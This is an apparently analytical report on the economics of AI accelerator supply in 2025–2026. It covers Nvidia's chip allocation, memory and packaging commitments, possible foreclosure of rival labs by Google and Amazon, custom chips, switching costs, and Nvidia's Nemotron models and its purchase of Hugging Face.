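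*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, identifies inflating orders during a shortage as one cause of large swings in orders. The inflated orders disappear once supply improves, and a supplier that relied on them is left with unwanted stock. Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001, after a shortage in which some customers had placed duplicate orders.

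The same problem makes Nvidia's estimate of demand uncertain, because the estimate comes from customers' forecasts. Based on the August figures, Nvidia can meet about 93% of real demand if those forecasts are 10% too high. Advance payments and orders that customers can't cancel make exaggeration expensive, which is another reason for a supplier to ask for them.

A different weakness of serving small orders first is that large buyers can get chips through small ones. If Nvidia sells chips to a neocloud to broaden its own customer base, the neocloud may rent them to Microsoft.

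A supplier can also divide its output according to past purchases, which rewards loyalty and removes the incentive to exaggerate new orders. If A, B and C bought 25, 15 and 10 units last year, they would get the same amounts as under the pro rata rule. But if B had bought 5 of its 15 units from AMD instead, its allocation would fall by about a quarter, from 25.5 to 18.9, even if nobody at the first supplier meant to punish it. A new customer would get nothing until the others had all they wanted.

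Nvidia doesn't publish its rule for allocating chips, but its sales give a rough indication. Between the April and October quarters, sales to hyperscalers rose 40%, from $43.1 billion to $60.1 billion, and sales to other data centre customers rose 48%, from $32.2 billion to $47.5 billion. Neither group crowded out the other, so Nvidia does not appear to fill all the largest orders first. These totals reveal little about individual companies, though, because a start-up could wait a year for a few thousand chips without visibly affecting them.

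### Buying memory and manufacturing in advance

Nvidia's own place in the queue depends on its orders to suppliers. By October, it had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies. At the margin Nvidia expects, its fiscal 2028 sales would cost about $204 billion to produce, so those supplies would cover nearly two years of production at that rate. The largest payments fall in the first three years, but Kress said in November that some agreements run to the end of the decade.

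Memory and manufacturing account for most of these commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* gives a figure of $160 billion for memory alone in July. The total for all supplies also rose by exactly $160 billion that quarter, so the figure may be that increase rather than the value of all Nvidia's memory orders. Memory is probably the largest item either way.

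Advance purchases work because suppliers fear building too much capacity. A memory factory costs more than $10 billion and takes years to complete, and prices can collapse before it opens. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year during such a slump. If Nvidia promises to buy a fixed amount for several years, the memory maker can expand with less risk, and Nvidia gets first claim on the new output.

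Until the new factory opens, a larger share for Nvidia means less for everyone else. Suppose the memory makers can produce 100 units and Nvidia raises its reservation from 60 to 70. Nvidia's supply rises by 17%, while the supply left for other buyers falls by 25%, from 40 units to 30. High-bandwidth memory also uses about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so makers of phones and PCs lose about three bits for each one that goes into an accelerator.

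In mid-2025, before the latest orders, Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's 2026 output of CoWoS, TSMC's main form of advanced packaging. It expected Broadcom to take 15% and AMD 11%. If these forecasts were roughly right, Nvidia had more than five times AMD's packaging capacity, so AMD could have designed a better chip and still been unable to take much of Nvidia's business that year.

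A well-prepared rival such as Google can still expand. Shipments of its TPUs through Broadcom grew elevenfold in two years, much faster than the market. Broadcom buys supplies in advance, and Hock Tan told investors in March 2026 that it had secured what it needed for its 2027 forecast. Smaller chip designers are in a worse position because they can't promise a memory maker billions of dollars of orders before they have sold their first product.

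A dominant buyer could in theory deprive its rivals of parts by ordering more than it needed. Nvidia's unmet demand is evidence against this motive for now, since it can sell everything it builds. The harm to competitors is the same whatever the motive, but an intent to deprive them would be more plausible if Nvidia kept buying at this rate after its own shortage ended.

Buying ahead also exposes Nvidia to losses if it misjudges what it can sell. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it recorded a $0.4 billion charge for H200 chips and parts that it had expected to sell in China. The loss was tiny for Nvidia, but its commitments are now almost a thousand times larger than that charge.

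### How TSMC and the memory makers choose

Before TSMC builds factories, it has to judge whether its customers' orders are real. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that he was nervous about spending more than $50 billion on new capacity that year, so he had asked cloud companies directly about their plans instead of relying only on the chip designers that place the orders. A designer has an advantage in such a check if it has several committed cloud customers or will use a factory for many years.

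Large customers also appeal to TSMC in person. Huang visited in November 2025 and asked for more wafers, and Wei declined to say how many. Kerravala reported that TSMC's leaders were at Nvidia's offices a year later, in the week of Nvidia's first earnings call after Huang's resignation. TSMC still has good reason to supply Nvidia's competitors. If it let one customer take nearly all of its advanced capacity, the customer would gain power over TSMC's prices, and a collapse in that customer's orders would leave TSMC's most expensive factories idle.

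Technical approval also limits whom memory makers can sell to, because each chip designer has to test and approve a supplier's high-bandwidth memory before using it. In 2025 AMD was already using an advanced type of Samsung's memory while Nvidia was still testing it. A memory maker that is struggling to pass Nvidia's tests may therefore have more to sell to AMD.

Memory makers also move capacity from one market to another. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory business, to improve supply for its "larger, strategic customers". Some labs are trying to secure memory without relying entirely on chip designers. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory equivalent to as many as 900,000 wafers a month, which commentators put at about 40% of world production. The letters were preliminary, so the memory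 makers had not reserved that output for OpenAI.

Memory makers ration by price much more than Nvidia does. Ordinary memory is fairly standard, buyers expect its price to rise and fall, and few of them can design a substitute. Nvidia sells a complicated system to customers who are considering alternatives, so it risks more by raising prices suddenly. This may explain why the memory shortage has reduced Nvidia's margin even though Nvidia has many more orders than it can fill.

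### Claims of favouritism

The clearest evidence about allocation comes from large reserved orders. Amazon's order for 2 million additional GPUs runs from the October 2026 quarter to July 2028, an average of 250,000 per quarter. The planned Ohio site would use 4.25 gigawatts for 1.5 million GPUs. With the same power per GPU, Amazon's order would use about 5.7 gigawatts. The order would be worth around $227 billion at Nvidia's Vera Rubin rate, or much less if it includes many older Blackwell systems.

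Amazon agreed at the same time to offer Nvidia's Nemotron models on its cloud and to use Nvidia's software for its warehouse robots. Nvidia announced these as parts of one partnership, but did not say Amazon had to accept them to get the chips. Such a large order leaves fewer chips for other buyers during the shortage. That alone isn't favouritism, since any supplier would welcome a customer that could commit to two years of purchases.

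Accusations of favouritism go back to the H100 shortage. Press reports in 2023 described Nvidia giving generous supplies to CoreWeave, in which it had recently invested $100 million, while larger cloud providers struggled to get enough. Nvidia had a motive to favour CoreWeave, which bought only Nvidia chips, while the larger providers were designing their own. But CoreWeave also specialised in GPUs and could install them quickly, so Nvidia could have reached the same result by giving priority to customers who were ready to use the chips.

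A more serious claim is that Nvidia delays deliveries to customers who buy from its competitors. Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip designer Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2024 that many of the companies he met would deny the meeting if Nvidia heard of it, because they feared Nvidia would make them wait longer for their chips. Scott Herkelman, a former head of AMD's graphics business, wrote at the time that such delays happened more often than people expected. Both men had worked for competitors, and neither publicly identified a customer whose order Nvidia had held back. Ross joined Nvidia in December 2025, when it licensed Groq's technology.

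Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told investors in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's Jensen Huang to dinner and begged him for GPUs, asking him to take more of their money. Ellison was at least partly joking, but few start-up founders could have met with Huang to make the same request.

Nvidia denies that it punishes anyone. When reports of a US antitrust inquiry appeared in September 2024, it said that it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever solution suited them best. Its largest deals since then support the denial. Nvidia has promised huge amounts of equipment to Amazon, which sells its own Trainium chips, and to OpenAI, which has ordered from both AMD and Broadcom.

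These examples are less informative about small customers. Nvidia would lose tens of billions of dollars in future sales if it drove Amazon or OpenAI away, but it could delay a start-up's order and lose almost nothing. The start-up would also have little to gain from complaining publicly about the company that controls its supply. The lack of named victims is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

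A customer that waited longer for Nvidia chips after buying AMD's could not easily prove retaliation, because an allocation rule based on past purchases, a data center that isn't ready or a missing part could cause the same delay. A fair test would check whether customers using rival chips waited longer than others that ordered similar systems at about the same time, counting only customers whose data centers were ready. Nvidia has the order and delivery records for this comparison, and an antitrust authority could demand them.

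## Suppliers that compete with the labs they supply

A lab that wants to depend less on Nvidia usually turns to Google or Amazon, which design the most widely used alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Both companies also sell their own AI models, so they might win some of a lab's customers by withholding chips from it, a motive that barely exists for Nvidia.

### Google and Anthropic

Google has used TPUs in its data centres since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. Its best-known outside customer is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. In October 2025 Google Cloud announced that Anthropic would have access to up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. A second agreement, in April 2026, added capacity from 2027. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the added capacity at 5 gigawatts and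 InterCapital puts it at about 3.5, perhaps because the smaller figure covers only what Broadcom will supply. By September Broadcom expected Anthropic to need far more, 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, according to 22V Research's (2026) reading of Broadcom's earnings call.

Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found that the contracts Anthropic published before its stock market listing let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google may therefore invest more if Claude sells well, which suggests that it doesn't plan to withhold the chips Claude needs.

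Like Nvidia, Google guarantees other companies' payments to win orders. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reported that by July Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September.

### Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 accelerators built for Anthropic. Amazon said Anthropic would be using more than a million of the chips by the end of the year. In April 2026 Anthropic signed up for as much as 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to InterCapital.

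The table shows both suppliers' positions when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The figures come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Value at the listing price | $147 billion | $161 billion |
| Money invested | $33 billion | $18 billion |
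| Anthropic's minimum payments | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it can convert them only while it owns no more than 12%. None of the shares in the table carry votes, so Google and Amazon can profit from Anthropic's success but cannot use their shares to choose its directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), such shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

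Amazon has similar ties to OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud computing from Amazon over seven years, all of it on Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion paid first and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion to its cloud contract and promised to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon now supplies and partly owns two labs whose models are much more popular than its own Nova family.

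These suppliers also control part of Anthropic's access to customers. Many businesses buy Claude through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Lichtenberg reports that these purchases brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, four times their share in 2023. The three companies keep a fee and can see what Anthropic charges.

### When refusing to supply pays

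An integrated supplier that refuses to supply a rival lab gives up its profit on the computing. In return it gains some of the customers whom the rival can no longer serve. Let M be the supplier's yearly profit from the computing and V the sales that the rival makes with it. The rival loses a share a of those sales, because it can replace only some of the chips. A share d of the lost sales moves to the supplier's own model, and the supplier makes a profit of g on each dollar of them. Refusing pays if

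a × d × g × V > M.

Suppose the lab pays the supplier $10 billion a year for computing, of which $4 billion is profit for the supplier, and makes $20 billion in sales. Suppose also that the supplier earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales that moves from the lab to the supplier's own model. The ratio of sales to computing costs is close to Anthropic's. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. The other numbers are assumptions.

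| $ billion a year | Rival can replace most of the chips | Rival has no other source |
|---|---|---|
| Sales the rival loses | 6 (30%) | 20 (100%) |
| Sales that move to the supplier's model | 1.5 (25% of those) | 12 (60% of those) |
| Supplier's profit on those sales | 0.75 | 6 |
| Profit given up on computing | 4 | 4 |
| Net result of refusing | −3.25 | +2 |

The supplier should sell in the first case and refuse in the second. It breaks even when it captures $8 billion of the rival's $20 billion.

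The table's figures are for chips that would earn nothing if the supplier refused the lab. In a shortage, the supplier can rent them to a bank or a drug company for the same price and lose no profit on computing. Refusing the lab could then gain the supplier up to $0.75 billion, even in the first case. A lab therefore has most to fear from a supplier with its own models when chips are scarce.

Google's shares in Anthropic give it a reason to keep supplying chips. If the rival in the second case made 25 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, refusal would cost the rival $5 billion a year, and an owner of 13.4% would bear $0.67 billion of that. This is less than the $2 billion a year gained from refusal, so refusal would still be profitable. But a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google about $15 billion, more than seven years of that gain, and the price would probably fall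 further if Anthropic lost its largest source of chips.

Refusing to supply a lab would also take time to benefit the supplier. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A lab in that position could protect its current sales for a while by cutting research. The supplier would lose the rent immediately and win customers only later, if the lab's next models turned out worse.

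### Does Google behave as the calculation predicts?

Google chose to supply Anthropic at very large scale during a shortage, when refusing would have cost it the least. It did so most likely because it expects that refusing would win it few of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic can buy from Amazon and Nvidia, and a business that gave up Claude might well choose OpenAI over Gemini. The contracts also last until 2033, long after the shortage should have ended. Outside orders help Google spread the cost of designing each TPU over more chips and justify reserving more memory and packaging.

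Antitrust law gives Google another reason for caution. US courts have found that it illegally monopolised search and parts of online advertising. In 2024 the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The department dropped that demand the following year, but cutting off Anthropic could prompt the department to revive it.

None of this rules out milder forms of foreclosure, such as delivering a rival lab's chips a few months late or reserving the newest generation for Gemini. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud suppliers may put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". A prospectus has to list nearly every risk, so this is only weak evidence that they do. The contracts might show whether they do, but Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out large parts of them, including prices. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's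 IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver capacity. A late delivery therefore costs Google some revenue, though it might harm Anthropic much more. The best test would be to compare when Anthropic and Google's own researchers received each generation of TPU.

Amazon has less reason to refuse. If Nova captured 10% of the lost sales in the second case instead of 60%, Amazon would gain $1 billion and give up $4 billion.

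The same calculation applies to SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI and rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic. Forlini puts the value of these deals at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. InterCapital reports that under the first deal, worth $1.25 billion a month, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Unless the later deals changed that clause, it would let a competitor take back its chips far faster than Anthropic could replace them.

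### Buying several kinds of chip

Labs protect themselves mainly by using more than one supplier. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and agreed in July 2026 to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). It has written software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, which it says took "years of significant investment". Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is also leasing data centres through outside partners to rely less on cloud providers that compete with it.

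OpenAI has spread its orders even more widely. Its announced plans include roughly 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, 10 gigawatts of its own chips, 6 from AMD and 2 of Trainium, so Nvidia accounts for about 40% of the total. Some of these plans are not binding, and OpenAI may cut orders for whichever chips disappoint it.

A lab can go further and commission its own design. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would design accelerators and Broadcom would develop them and supply the racks and networking. OpenAI says the first chip, Jalapeño, beats Nvidia's Blackwell. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, in the month OpenAI made this claim, which shows how hard it is to keep up with a competitor that releases new products so often.

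A custom chip has to perform well as well as be cheap, because the building and power supply cost the same whichever chips are used. Nvidia's equipment costs about $40 billion per gigawatt, and everything else costs about $20 billion. If custom equipment cost 30% less, the total would fall from $60 billion to $48 billion, so the custom chips would save money only if they did more than 80% as much work per gigawatt as Nvidia's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at Stanford in 2024 that competitors' chips would not be cheap enough even if they were free. On these figures, free chips would be worth using if they did more than a third as much work per gigawatt as Nvidia's.

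Commissioning a chip can also replace one dependence with another. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease chips from Broadcom. Rijo found that the loans normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash, so each billion dollars would grow to about $1.56 billion if left unpaid for five years. Google has tried to avoid relying on one design partner. *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) reported that the company has brought Marvell into its TPU work.

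### What switching costs

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, dates from 2007, and most AI researchers learned the field using it. They usually write models in a more general framework such as PyTorch, which other chips can also run. But the models rely on kernels, short programs written to carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as a particular chip allows. A model may run on a new chip within days, but only at a fraction of its potential speed until engineers rewrite its most important kernels.

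This cost hardly matters to a frontier lab. Three hundred specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $300 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's annual computing bill at its second-quarter rate. A start-up that spends $50 million a year on computing might save $15 million by moving to chips that are 30% cheaper, but ten such specialists would use up two-thirds of the saving. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia's sales to small customers much better than its sales to the labs.

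Networking requires further work. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many and try to keep the parts that exchange the most data close together. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Google connects up to 9,216 of its TPUv7 chips, but each links directly to only a few neighbours. A division that suits one layout can leave chips on the other waiting for data.

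TPUs, Trainium chips and OpenAI's accelerators also compete with Nvidia's chips for wafers and memory. A lab with a finished chip design but no reserved manufacturing capacity has to wait, however good its software is.

### Evidence from frontier models

Google has trained frontier models without Nvidia, but it designed its chips and software together over a decade. Anthropic's experience is more relevant to other labs because the company adapted to chips that others had designed. Claude has stayed among the strongest models while Anthropic has trained and served it on three kinds of chip.

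In August and September 2025, some users received noticeably worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping bugs, two of which involved TPUs. One of these two was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other was a fault in the software that translates programs for TPUs, which could make Claude overlook the most probable next word. The bugs took weeks to diagnose, partly because the symptoms differed between kinds of chip.

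Less mature chips have caused worse problems. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's accelerators, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had returned to Nvidia's for training but used Huawei's for inference. Custom designs can also arrive late. Microsoft released its Maia 200 accelerator in January 2026, after *The Information* had reported a delay of at least six months.

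Labs can generally adopt a new chip more easily for inference than for training. A fault in a training run can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips, whereas a failed answer affects one user. A lab can also move a small part of its inference traffic to the new chip and compare the results. Huang's description of rival chips as specialised in inference is therefore fair for many of them, though not for TPUs or Trainium. But specialisation in inference is less reassuring for Nvidia than he suggests, because inference is the part of the market that grows with the number of users.

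### Nvidia's response and the Groq licence

Nvidia's main response is to improve its own systems quickly. It also tries to earn money from competing designs. Since 2025 it has licensed NVLink, its fast chip-to-chip connection, for use with other companies' accelerators, and Amazon plans to support NVLink in Trainium4.

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, which designed chips for very fast inference. Groq's chips keep a model's parameters in on-chip memory, where the arithmetic units can reach them almost at once. But this memory is small. Groq's first chip had 230 megabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes of off-chip memory for Nvidia's H100, so a large model had to be spread across hundreds of Groq chips.

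The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could license the same technology to others. But its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff moved to Nvidia, so a second licensee would get the designs without most of the people who understood them. Groq remained an independent company with a new chief executive and kept its cloud service. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion, nearly three times the whole company's valuation three months earlier.

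Nvidia's accounts make its deal with Groq look much like an acquisition. A company records goodwill when it buys a business for more than its identifiable assets are worth. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that its goodwill rose from $5.2 billion to $20.8 billion in the year to January 2026, and Nvidia announced no other purchase that could explain most of the increase. It also lists a $2.9 billion payment under Groq's name in the following six months. The form of the deal matters because US merger rules can treat an exclusive patent licence as an acquisition that needs review, but they generally don't treat a non-exclusive one that way.

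By August 2026 Nvidia had put a rack of Groq's chips into full production. Nvidia said the rack produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative on one benchmark. Huang expects customers to add such racks for services that can charge extra for speed, but he told investors that most data centres would contain only Vera Rubin. The deal therefore filled a gap in Nvidia's range and removed an independent competitor. Nvidia still has competitors in fast inference, notably Cerebras, which has a large contract with OpenAI.

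### How far the alternatives limit Nvidia

The largest labs can already bargain with suppliers by threatening to leave. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia computing before using any TPUs, because the threat had helped it win investment from Nvidia. That figure is too high, since Nvidia was to receive shares for its money and later cut the planned investment from $100 billion to $30 billion. It is still plausible that the threat saved OpenAI money. Nvidia was willing to guarantee OpenAI's rent in exchange for a site closed to competing chips, which suggests that it takes the threat seriously.

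Nvidia's margins have fallen slightly because of memory prices, but competition has not yet forced them down. Every supplier is selling all it can make, so if a lab leaves Nvidia, another customer will buy the chips the lab would have taken. Rival chips should limit Nvidia's prices much more once supply catches up with demand. Until then, they mainly make it harder for Nvidia to harm a large lab by refusing to sell to it.

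Smaller companies can rent TPUs or Trainium without designing anything, but they have fewer engineers to adapt their software, and they switch from a supplier without a cloud to one that may sell a competing product. Anthropic has already made that switch on a huge scale. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases. These are presumably for TPUs, and together with Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon they come to $392.5 billion. Forlini puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion and Downing puts them at $800 billion, so chips designed by Google and Amazon, its two biggest corporate shareholders, probably account for between half and 70% of the total.

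## Models built by chip suppliers

Google and Amazon charge for access to their models. Nvidia publishes most of its models for anyone to download, and it profits when people buy chips to run them. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models.

### Nemotron

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of language models. Nvidia (2025) announced the third generation in December 2025 in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra. Super followed in March 2026, and Ultra, designed for long-running agents, followed in June. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) announced two additions, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which reads images as well as text, and Bolt.

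Nvidia designed these models mainly for speed. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small part of the model selects which groups of parameters process each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter used, so Super needs about 24 billion operations per token instead of 240 billion. It still needs enough memory for all 120 billion parameters.

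Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and methods to themselves, so others can use the model but can't rebuild it. Nvidia publishes much more. According to Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super Launch Targets Enterprise AI Agent Market*, it released Super with over 10 trillion tokens of training data and 15 reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that score a model's attempts. The licence allows commercial use. Nvidia can be this open because a competitor that uses its data and methods to build a better model will probably train it on Nvidia's chips.

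Super was a fast model of middling ability. In March 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Super 36 points on its general index, compared with 33 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, 42 for a similarly sized Qwen3.5 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and about 57 for the best closed models. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise credited Alibaba and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, with the most capable open-weight models.

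Nemotron can do better on narrow tasks after further training. The biotech company Lila Sciences adapted Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to design recipes for quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. The adapted model reached 61% accuracy, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and cost much less to run, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026). The example comes from an Nvidia press release, and a specialised model should beat a general one at its speciality.

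On 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027 and promised "frontier accuracy" at five times the speed of comparable models. Hintze pointed out in *KI-Agenten auf Speed* that there were no independent test results yet.

### Robots, cars and the cost of computing

Cosmos is a family of models that predict how a physical scene will change. Developers use them to simulate situations that would be slow or dangerous to film, such as a near-collision, and train robots and cars on the results. GR00T models control robots. Nvidia built the newest, GR00T 2, on Cosmos so that robots can learn skills from human demonstrations and those skills can transfer to robots with different bodies. Alpamayo models plan the movements of self-driving vehicles, and smaller families handle tables of business data, biology and the calibration of quantum computers.

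In July 2026, Nvidia had $29 billion of cloud commitments, which pay for computing to develop all of these and its self-driving software. It expects to spend $3 billion of this by January 2027, $8 billion in fiscal 2028 and the rest by fiscal 2032 or later. Its research computing costs in the July quarter rose 127% from a year earlier. *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports a plan to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. According to Boardroom Alpha, Nvidia's cloud agreements totaled the same amount in October 2025, so the two figures probably cover much the same money and shouldn't be added together.

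Anthropic spent on computing at a rate of about $22 billion a year in the second quarter. The $8 billion Nvidia has committed for fiscal 2028 is about a third of that, and it has to cover robots and cars as well as language models. Nvidia also owns computers, which narrows the gap, but the commitments look too small for a company that intends to match the leading labs.

They are also small compared with what Nvidia could gain. At the gross margin it expects for fiscal 2028, Nvidia would recover the $29 billion from about $40 billion of extra chip sales, or 5% of that year's expected revenue.

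### Why Nvidia gives models away

Nvidia pays to build its own free models even though good ones from Alibaba and others already help to sell chips. Its quarterly report gives a reason: demand for Nvidia's chips could fall if developers ran open models mainly on competitors' chips. *Open-Source Speed Demon* noted reports that DeepSeek had trained an upcoming model entirely on Huawei's chips. If the best free models ran best on Huawei's hardware, developers outside China would have a reason to try it.

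Model work also helps Nvidia design chips. Designers have to decide years ahead which operations a chip should do fastest, and training large models shows them where current chips waste time. Nvidia trained Super largely in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that its Blackwell chips process directly. This motive explains why Nvidia trains models but not why it publishes the data.

Another motive is to win customers outside the few large labs. Briski lists SAP, Shopify and Salesforce among the companies that build on Nemotron, and Nvidia told investors in August that leading Japanese companies were doing the same. Whether this sells more chips depends on what these companies would otherwise have used. Nvidia gains revenue if a company switches from Claude running on Google's TPUs to Nemotron running on rented Nvidia GPUs. If the company switches from a large OpenAI model that already runs on Nvidia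 GPUs, it might need fewer of them than OpenAI did. Nvidia could still benefit in that case, because such a company is unlikely to design its own chip.

Nvidia also presents its models as an American answer to Chinese ones. It announced the December models in Washington as a way to advance "U.S. technology leadership", but six weeks earlier it had presented many of the same families in Berlin as a foundation for Europe's "sovereign intelligence". The patriotic argument looks like marketing that Nvidia adapts to its audience, although Chinese models running on Chinese chips are a real commercial threat.

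Nvidia's future decisions could help distinguish these motives. Suppose another Western company published an excellent open model that ran best on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia mainly feared losing developers to Huawei, it could then spend less on its own models. If it mainly wanted to improve its chips, it would keep training models and might publish less about them. Data on what Nemotron's users ran before, and on whose chips, would show whether the models bring in new customers. So far, Nvidia's emphasis on modest sizes, low running costs and easy customisation best fits the search for smaller customers.

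### Competing with the largest customers

Nvidia would risk a lot by competing directly with the labs. The labs that need its financial backing should bring it about $130 billion in gross profit in fiscal 2028. If Nvidia launched a paid rival to Claude and took a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, it would bring in $4.6 billion a year before costs, based on Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If the labs responded by moving 4% of their orders to other chips, Nvidia would lose $5.2 billion in gross profit. Competing would also reduce the value of Nvidia's shares in the labs.

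A free model can hurt the labs too, by limiting what they can charge for simple tasks. But it doesn't give Nvidia a subscription business to protect, and the labs can learn from the published methods.

In March 2026, Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with eight other companies, including Mistral, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, to build an open model that will underpin Nemotron 4 (Nvidia, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a founding member. The coalition makes Nvidia look less like a lone competitor, but it also strengthens companies that compete with those two labs.

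Nvidia's restraint may not last. Coding and office work, which Nvidia names as the main uses of Nemotron 4 Super, are among the labs' most valuable markets. Stan (2026) reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that Nvidia was also discussing either buying Reflection AI, an open-model developer it already partly owns, or investing more in it. Keeping its best model private and charging for access would be much clearer evidence of a change in strategy than releasing a stronger free model.

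### Hugging Face

Nvidia announced that it would pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia would need about $18 billion of extra chip sales to recover the price.

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. The company also maintains Transformers, a popular software library for running them, and add-ons that make models work on TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips. Hugging Face's owner can see which models are becoming popular and which companies are downloading them. That information would help Nvidia plan its products and notice customers who were preparing to switch to other chips.

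Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to every developer and every kind of chip. Breaking this promise openly would be foolish, because developers could easily publish their model files elsewhere, such as on Alibaba's ModelScope. Neglect would be harder to detect. If Hugging Face's engineers supported new models on Nvidia's chips at once and on AMD's two months later, many users would choose Nvidia even though no one had excluded AMD. Comparing these delays before and after the purchase would be a good test for such neglect.

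Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Stan, citing Reuters, reported in October that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm its rivals. The department was already investigating how Nvidia sells chips and invests in other companies.

The purchase would also give Nvidia a say in which models stay available on Hugging Face. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on posts from a forum full of hate speech. As owner, Nvidia would be responsible for such decisions about its own models and its competitors' models, while also earning money from the chips that run them.

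### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei designs Ascend accelerators, runs a cloud and builds the Pangu models, so it resembles Google more than Nvidia. It has promoted Pangu mainly for industries such as mining, railways and weather forecasting.

Pangu also shows that Ascend chips can train large models. *Pangu Ultra* (Yin et al., 2025) describes how Huawei trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. At about six operations per parameter used for each token, the training took roughly 10^25 operations. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super needed about a sixth as much computation because it used only 12 billion parameters at a time, though it was trained on about 25 trillion tokens. Huawei reported that its model competed with DeepSeek's R1. The result is notable given that DeepSeek reportedly failed with Ascend chips later that year.

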